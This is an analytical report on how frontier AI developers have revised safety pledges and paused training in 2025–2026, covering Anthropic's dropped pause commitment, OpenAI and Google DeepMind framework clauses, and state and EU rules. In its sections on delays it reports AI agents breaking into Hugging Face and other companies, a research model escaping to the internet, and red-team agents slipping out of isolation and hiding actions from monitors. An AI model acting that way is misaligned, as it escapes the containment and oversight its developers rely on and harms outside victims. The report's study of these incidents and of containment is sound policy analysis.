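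Anthropic's main objection is that a promise by one company does not bind its rivals. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, a pause could cost the developer money and also make the world less safe.

Whether that is right depends on how rivals respond and on how much safer the careful developer is. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the next dangerous system. The risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent if the careful developer builds it and 3 per cent if either of the others does, so the average risk is about 2.3 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 3 per cent. But if its pause leads the other two, or their governments, to bring their risk down to 2 per cent, the pause makes everyone safer. In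 Gan's simulation, where the labs are equally careful, one lab's restraint lowers the risk. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is considerably safer than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself.

#### Promises in court

Written promises also create legal risks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that writes a strict trigger today may therefore become legally bound by it.

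Anthropic now lists a Frontier Compliance Framework on its website beside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says in the policy that it handles requirements such as SB 53's separately. Keeping two documents lets Anthropic be more ambitious in the voluntary one than in the one that regulators enforce. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Calvin's criticism and part of Amodei's reply, which lists decisions he considers costly to the company, including its support for SB 53.

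But legal risk can also make a company more open. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, because of what it expected from future models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change, citing Gizmodo.

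Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The law against misleading investors, which carries heavy penalties, may have done more to prompt this statement than the voluntary policy that defined the threshold.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. The original text required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

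The first policy also set precise numbers. Anthropic was to test its models at least every three months, devote 1 per cent of computing power to drawing out their full abilities, and leave a sixfold margin before the next threshold. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks, and left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests. One set of tests was also not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track whether it was following the policy.

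Version 2.0, released in October 2024, provided that flexibility. It still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but replaced specified tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, as defined in 2023, did not warrant the next level of safeguards and would now trigger more testing instead. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

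In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the one below it. In May it narrowed its security standard for the next level, AI Safety Level 3, to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that model theft was not the main danger at that level. Eight days after this change, it applied the standard to a new model for the first time. Still, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

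On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that total risk depends on many developers, so a promise to keep its own risk low regardless of what others did could make things worse. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also cited the lack of agreement on federal AI regulation.

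#### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If it has built or is about to build one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

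Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. A developer loses little by delaying when it has a long lead or knows that its rivals are being careful too. Anthropic has therefore retained its promise mainly for the cases in which it would lose least by honoring it.

The Indian Express describes the new policy as allowing Anthropic to continue if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model. The exemption is wider than that, because it also applies if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model.

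Anthropic accepted some new constraints in return. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Since April the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These constraints add checks to Anthropic's decision process but don't require it to reach any particular decision.

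Anthropic most recently revised its policy in July 2026, when it changed the threshold for automated research. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the doubling would give no reason to expect further acceleration. Eastern Eye dates the policy's last update to August, probably because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the revisions since the previous report, came out that month.

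Several changes came shortly before the rules they affected were likely to matter, but the timing alone doesn't reveal the motive. A company might change a rule then to avoid a promise that has become burdensome. An honest company might also make corrections then, because people learn most about a threshold as they approach it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which other people had relied, and that this makes future cooperation between developers, and between developers and governments, harder. But the newsletter also credits the company for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. If he is right, Anthropic was wrong to make the promise. But the people who relied on it have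 still lost something.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development if the capability was "Critical". It also allowed OpenAI to reduce those safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, so its own safeguards could achieve less.

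OpenAI attached conditions to this exemption. It would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition limits how far a series of such adjustments can weaken safeguards, because each developer that followed the same rule would have to keep stronger safeguards than the one it was reacting to. But it offers little protection if the first rival has almost no safeguards.

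In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, argued that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer of similar systems adopts them. It therefore described them as recommendations for the whole industry. It also warned that its own use of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exemption because Google DeepMind could rely on it even if no rival had released anything.

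The argument is stronger for blocking misuse than for containing a developer's own agents. If criminals can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same request on one's own model prevents little harm. But OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face whether or not another company's agents were also uncontained, and containing them would have prevented all of that harm. A developer therefore has much less reason to make containment depend on what its rivals do.

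All three companies qualified their duties in similar ways, though only Anthropic had to withdraw a prominent promise to do so. Their stated reasons fit the race models well, but are also convenient, since each company can cite the others as justification.

### Triggers that governments proposed

If the main problem is that rivals are not bound, developers should welcome laws that bind everyone. Their record is mixed.

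In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill left much of the protocol's content to the developer, but the state could have enforced the protocol.

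OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too, and Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported it.

Anthropic at first asked for amendments. In July 2024 it objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe methods. It proposed holding companies responsible for catastrophes that their protocols failed to prevent. Legislators accepted some of its proposals. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous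 their uses were.

Anthropic's first position is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a trigger, which is to make a developer act before any harm occurs. Penalties after a disaster also deter least when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. But a developer can consistently believe both that triggers are useful and that a government agency would choose bad ones.

SB 53, which followed a year later, contains no state-defined point at which a developer must stop. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or reached a testing agreement with the federal government.

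The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and not proceed when the risk is unacceptable. This is close to a codified trigger, except that each developer proposes its own levels.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, though Google complained that parts of the EU's rules could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. XAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. Signing is only weak evidence that a company welcomes triggers, because developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that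 they comply.

A more recent case is a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in autumn 2026. Calvin says the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model's development or release. Thezvi found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill Anthropic had based it on.

On this evidence, developers object more to triggers that someone else sets or enforces than to triggers in general. Several accepted the EU's version, in which they choose the levels, but resisted California's SB 1047, under which a court might have judged their choices. The pattern has exceptions, and public positions may differ from what lobbyists ask for in private. But the argument about unbound rivals does not explain developers' wish to control the trigger, because SB 1047 would have covered every large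 developer that did business in California.

### The case for discretion

Thresholds written early can be too strict for some risks and miss others. Anthropic chose self-copying as a trigger in 2023 partly because it needed some threshold while it learned more about the dangers, and a year later it decided that this one was too strict. It also warned that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks. A company that had to follow its 2023 list exactly could have spent heavily on a minor danger and overlooked a larger one.

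Even a well-chosen threshold may be hard to measure. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that this meant the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers, because doubling what researchers produce need not double the pace of progress. In July, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

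METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the same difficulty when it examined confidential data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

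A difference of 1.5 per cent is far smaller than the likely error in such an estimate. If the policy had required a pause at 2, whether Anthropic lost billions of dollars could have depended on which of two reasonable methods of calculation it used, so its staff would have had a strong reason to prefer the one that gave the lower figure.

Removing the pause may therefore have made Anthropic more candid. In November it declared that it had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest released model had. It relied on expectations because benchmark results lag behind the research that produces them, and waiting for proof could have meant acting too late. The declaration came nine days before the company's shares began trading, and it might have been much harder to make if it had also required Anthropic to pause.

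Developers using their judgement can also be stricter than their rules require. Anthropic's policy in February 2026 required a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models only once a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it did not want to rely on a subjective judgement about the threshold. But such reports cost far less than a delay. Cases where caution meant giving up sales are better evidence of how developers use their discretion.

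Part of the case against discretion is that the people who exercise it may not give enough weight to society's losses. In the example with the unreliable test, the developer judged the chance of danger correctly but ignored every alarm because it counted only its own losses, so it released models that society would have wanted it to delay. The people who approve Anthropic's risk assessments are also responsible for its revenue, or at least report to someone who is.

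Anthropic itself gives a good argument for fixed duties. It regards its earlier policies as a successful "forcing function" because public deadlines and requirements pushed the company to do difficult work. It notes that this work requires cooperation between teams and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. In such a conflict, a written rule gives the safety team something as definite to cite as the product team's revenue from a release, whereas a goal that the company may revise is less useful.

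Critics of version 3.0 also draw the opposite conclusion from the problem of measurement. In a second post under the same title, thezvi relays an argument by another commentator, aysja, that if Anthropic cannot reliably measure when its models become dangerous, it has reason to be more cautious. The newsletter calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Much of the case for discretion concerns tests, and a developer can make its tests flexible without giving up its duty to act. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic could choose how to assess a model but still promised not to proceed without adequate safeguards. It had given up fixed tests because measurement is difficult. It later gave up the duty to pause, mainly because of its competitors, so the case for that decision depends on whether it is right about how they would behave.

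### What a credible promise would need

A company can benefit from promising to go slowly if the promise persuades rivals to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that devices for making such commitments can improve welfare, though only in some environments. Rivals will respond only if they expect the company to keep its word, which may help explain why developers are withdrawing their promises.

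In the toy contest between two firms, the firm that bound itself to a slower speed gained about 1 per cent because its rival slowed down as well. Once the rival has slowed, the firm can gain a further 1.2 per cent by secretly speeding up again. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the first gain is about $3.4 billion and the second is another $4.1 billion. The rival can work this out, so it will slow down by the full amount only if breaking the promise would cost the firm more than $4.1 billion.

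A developer that breaks its word might face a penalty of that size through damage to its reputation, since it may lose staff, customers and political support. Anthropic's experience suggests the penalty is smaller. Its revenue grew quickly after it dropped the pledge in February, and investors valued it at well over $1 trillion in November. Rapid growth across the market may have hidden some damage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. Even so, rivals now have less reason to rely on a voluntary pledge.

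A developer could make its promise harder to withdraw. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down in response to the promise might get no warning. A one-year notice period would give the rival time to react, as would a rule that let an outside body veto any weakening of the policy. The developer could also deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise, which would set a definite price on doing so.

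Rivals would also need to know whether the developer had reached the trigger. Anthropic's declaration in November relies on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. Zinner reports that Anthropic kept METR from publishing material that included such forecasts, and that Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. So the evidence that rivals need to verify the promise could also help them overtake the company that made it.

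An outside reviewer can ease this conflict by examining the evidence on the rivals' behalf. METR could see Anthropic's data. Anthropic could remove confidential details from METR's review, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on those details. Rivals would still have to trust the reviewer, and the reviewer would have to reach a clear answer, which METR could not do on the evidence from July. A trigger based on something simpler, such as the computing power used in training, would be easier to check but a worse guide to danger, so it would more often stop safe models and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

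Developers could also make promises that apply only if others act the same way. Anthropic's pledge to match careful competitors is an example, and it puts the company at little disadvantage if rivals turn out to be careless. If every developer made such a pledge and could prove it was keeping its word, all of them could slow down without any having to go first. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a model past the threshold, so one secretive company is enough to release it from the pledge.

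## What have developers done when safety meant delay?

Frontier developers have sometimes held back a finished model, or stopped training a new one, because they were worried about safety. These delays are better evidence than written promises of how much developers will give up for caution, since a delay means losing sales, research time or both. But a late model isn't always a sign of caution, because a company that has fallen behind schedule may prefer to say that it is being careful. Infobae, in a Spanish summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Anthropic in 2025, notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all been late with new versions of their most advanced models.

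### Two early cases at Anthropic

In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might use it to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae, he told the team to take the time it needed, and found the decision painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

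Anthropic's written policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make such weapons. If Anthropic could not add these safeguards at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release. Nobody yet knew whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was such a model, so the policy did not settle the matter, and Amodei chose to wait for the answer.

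The hold cost Anthropic little. Its annual revenue was then running at between $1 billion and $2 billion, so a week's sales came to $20 million to $40 million, and it presumably kept selling its older models. The hold could have cost far more if it had unsettled the investors.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen customers. Two months earlier it had dropped its pledge to pause, so this was apparently a judgement too. A developer loses less by restricting a release than by withholding the model altogether, because the chosen customers can pay for it and the developer's own researchers can use it. Anthropic did not keep the restriction for later models in the line. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, among the company's publicly available models.

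### OpenAI's pauses and the two Astra models

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post.

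Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI therefore gave up progress on future models but few, if any, current sales. It says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Some of the cost will outlast the pause, because the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

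The intrusion was only one reason OpenAI slowed down. On 7 August it had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest case of a written trigger affecting a developer's schedule. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and on 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to better-protected systems, with safety and alignment work given priority. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. The company was therefore partly deciding what the trigger required after a model had activated it.

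In September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cybersecurity features limited. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, the highest in the framework. That classification delayed some of the work for a few weeks and narrowed the product, but it did not prevent a release. Most customers have no use for advanced hacking skills, so the restriction probably cost OpenAI much less than withholding the whole model.

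A second pause followed almost at once. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, but it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October. During the pause it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

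One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Corrected versions have since been released. Everyone who relies on Brotli gains from the repair, so part of the benefit of OpenAI's 11-day delay went to people who gave up nothing for it.

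OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, so the case for restarting rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

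Both training pauses have ended, but GPT-6.1 Astra apparently remains shelved. OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, and KTVU reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's October announcement concerned training and internal use, not the release of this model. Abandoning a finished model costs a developer more than delaying it, because no sales offset the expense of training, though the developer can still use what it learned in the next model.

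Meta has also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though it is unclear how long the delay lasted or what it cost. On 5 August Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test let it reach the internet. It is unclear what part this earlier incident played in the delay. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it considers as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and at financial and legal questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. If Muse Wonder was the delayed model, the delay was short.

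### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic plans to use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment.

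Amodei wrote that Anthropic paused pretraining because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, not because of any safety or security incident or credible concern about one. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The pause was a judgement, since the company raised its standard at about the time it found that it fell short. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide what would satisfy it.

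The announcement covered several restrictions, though some headlines described it as the delay of a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two of the others. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous uses of a model. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly" but gave no figure.

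Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Rojas points out that it had released new ones in September, October and November, so customers are unlikely to notice the delay for some time. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects.

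The last restriction concerns the use of AI to build better AI. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. During the wait, researchers may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

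If a developer finishes such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 11 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between half and three quarters. The loss to research would be smaller than these shares, because the developer could keep using its previous model. Fourteen days is therefore a mild restraint, and some of it may overlap with tests Anthropic would have run anyway.

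Readers of StanislavKrym's post discussed whether the postponement was real. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training, as usual. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was itself a sacrifice. A third thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. These replies are reasonable, but they do not show how much later the run will start because of the pause. On the last day of November, Amodei said the run had originally been due to start that month. A developer could make later delays easier to believe by telling an outside evaluator its training schedule in advance.

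### The price of six weeks

Anthropic reportedly told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $16.96 billion from the amended filing. Either figure comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If, for example, a delay cost the company a tenth of its revenue for as long as it lasted, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion.

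That is about four days' sales. Business Standard reports a gross margin of 85 per cent, so Anthropic would lose nearly $0.7 billion in gross profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had returned to an operating loss, which Financial Express puts at $567 million. Such a delay would have more than doubled that loss.

The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the true share may be close to zero at first, because postponing a training run doesn't withdraw any existing product from sale. A training delay could even raise revenue for a few weeks if Anthropic, which has been short of computing power, serves more customers with the machines that would have trained the new model.

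Most of the cost would come later, when customers would otherwise have been buying the new model. If postponing growth by a month costs roughly $10 billion, as estimated earlier, a six-week delay would cost about $14 billion over the following year. This is a high estimate, since Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

#### What a lost place could cost

A delay may also let a rival get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead and put a company with a one-month lead behind its rival.

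The effect could compound. In another invented example, Anthropic's revenue would grow by 45 per cent a quarter if it stayed in first place, but by 35 per cent if it fell to second. Starting from $16.8 billion, two quarters in second place would cost it about $6.4 billion in sales. Its quarterly revenue would then be 13 per cent lower than if it had stayed first, and that gap would remain even if growth returned to 45 per cent. Investors would probably react before the slower growth appeared in the sales figures. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion after its debut, so a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $13 billion, some sixteen times the first estimate.

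How far a developer falls behind when it pauses depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic. If the pauses were equally disruptive, Anthropic would lose only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's troubles and Chinese developers' slower progress had made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

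These estimates also imply how much a developer must expect a delay to lower the chance of a serious failure before it would choose to delay. In the first section's example, such a failure costs the developer $50 billion and society $500 billion. If the developer counts only its own losses, a $0.8 billion delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 1.6 percentage points. If the delay costs $6.4 billion because the developer loses its place, it must lower the chance by almost 13 percentage points.

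The second delay has a quite different cost for society, because most of the revenue that a developer loses to a rival is the rival's gain. Suppose that the real cost is still $0.8 billion, and that for each of those dollars, customers also have to wait for $3 in benefits. The delay is then worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of failure by about 0.6 percentage points. A developer that fears losing its place can therefore refuse a delay that would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

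Investors did not seem to share this fear in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, adding roughly $200 billion to the company's value. Investors may have concluded that the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or that rivals would slow down too. They may also have been responding to unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which would be a sign of technical strength if true. Nolan (2026) describes these rumours in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading cannot separate these explanations, but it makes it harder to argue that shareholders will always punish a delay.

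### What the order of events suggests

These cases may show that caution can be in a developer's own interest, so companies will sometimes delay without anyone forcing them to. Alternatively, developers may have become cautious only after public failures had made carelessness harmful to their business. Delays before any scandal would support the first reading, since the second predicts them only afterwards.

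| Delay | What came before it | Trigger or judgement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A private warning from the safety team | Judgement, with a written threshold in the background | Almost a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No public failure like those of the summer | Apparently judgement | No more than seven months, to judge by Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face intrusion; evidence about Astra's abilities | Both | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
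| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model's escape, which OpenAI says it contained | Judgement | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns, after the summer's incidents | Judgement | Apparently continuing |
| A Muse model, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident, according to Anthropic, but months of public criticism | Judgement | At least six weeks |

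The two early cases support the first reading, since at least one developer was willing to give up some sales before the events of the summer. In February 2025 Anthropic had good commercial reasons to hurry and no scandal to recover from, although the sums involved were small. It restricted Mythos Preview three months before the Hugging Face intrusion became public.

OpenAI's conduct fits the second reading better. The company had warnings from late May, but it halted training only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services that OpenAI did not name. A two-week pause in early June would probably have cost the company no more than the one it took later, and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. By September it was more willing to stop, and it paused for 11 days over an escape that it said it had contained.

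The incidents also appear to have changed what developers were willing to delay. In the two cases before July, Anthropic held back a finished model from customers. Afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training. Delaying a release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested.

The November postponement is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic denies that an incident prompted it, but the company was under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic also announced the postponement after raising its money, whereas in February 2025 it was still negotiating with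 investors. If it extends the delay in January while OpenAI and Google press ahead, that will be stronger evidence of how much it is willing to lose for safety.

The order of public events can also mislead, because companies often know about a failure long before anyone else does. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. If Google had delayed a model in June, outsiders would have taken the delay for unprompted caution. This is a reason to give the early cases and Anthropic's denial in November less weight than they would deserve if developers reported incidents promptly.

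The two readings are partly compatible. A public failure brings lawsuits, repairs and suspicious customers, all of which raise the private return on caution. A selfish company might therefore delay willingly after an accident, but that incentive would come too late to protect the first victims.

We also cannot tell how often developers choose caution, because companies have good reason to publicise a delay but little reason to mention one they considered and rejected. The public learned of OpenAI's decision to carry on in May only because the intrusion led to an investigation.

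## How much do developers spend on safety, and is it too little?

Developers delay a model only occasionally, but they pay for safety staff and computing power every day. They disclose little about either. The public evidence is mainly an outside count of staff, data on one week of Anthropic's computing, and OpenAI's estimate of the cost of its new monitoring.

### Staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the leading developers how many people they employ on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to the column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

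The count could be too low, because a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online. It could also be too high, because Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Glass.ai's definition of safety covered protecting users' mental health as well as security and alignment, so fewer than 373 people were probably working to prevent a catastrophe.

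OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. The objection is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it without numbers. If Glass.ai found only one in three of the safety staff, the true share would be about 10 per cent.

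Safety staffing has changed since Glass.ai's count in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams by August, including several senior alignment researchers. In November, Anthropic announced the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur. The two groups together outnumber the 119 people Glass.ai found, although Anthropic may define safety work differently.

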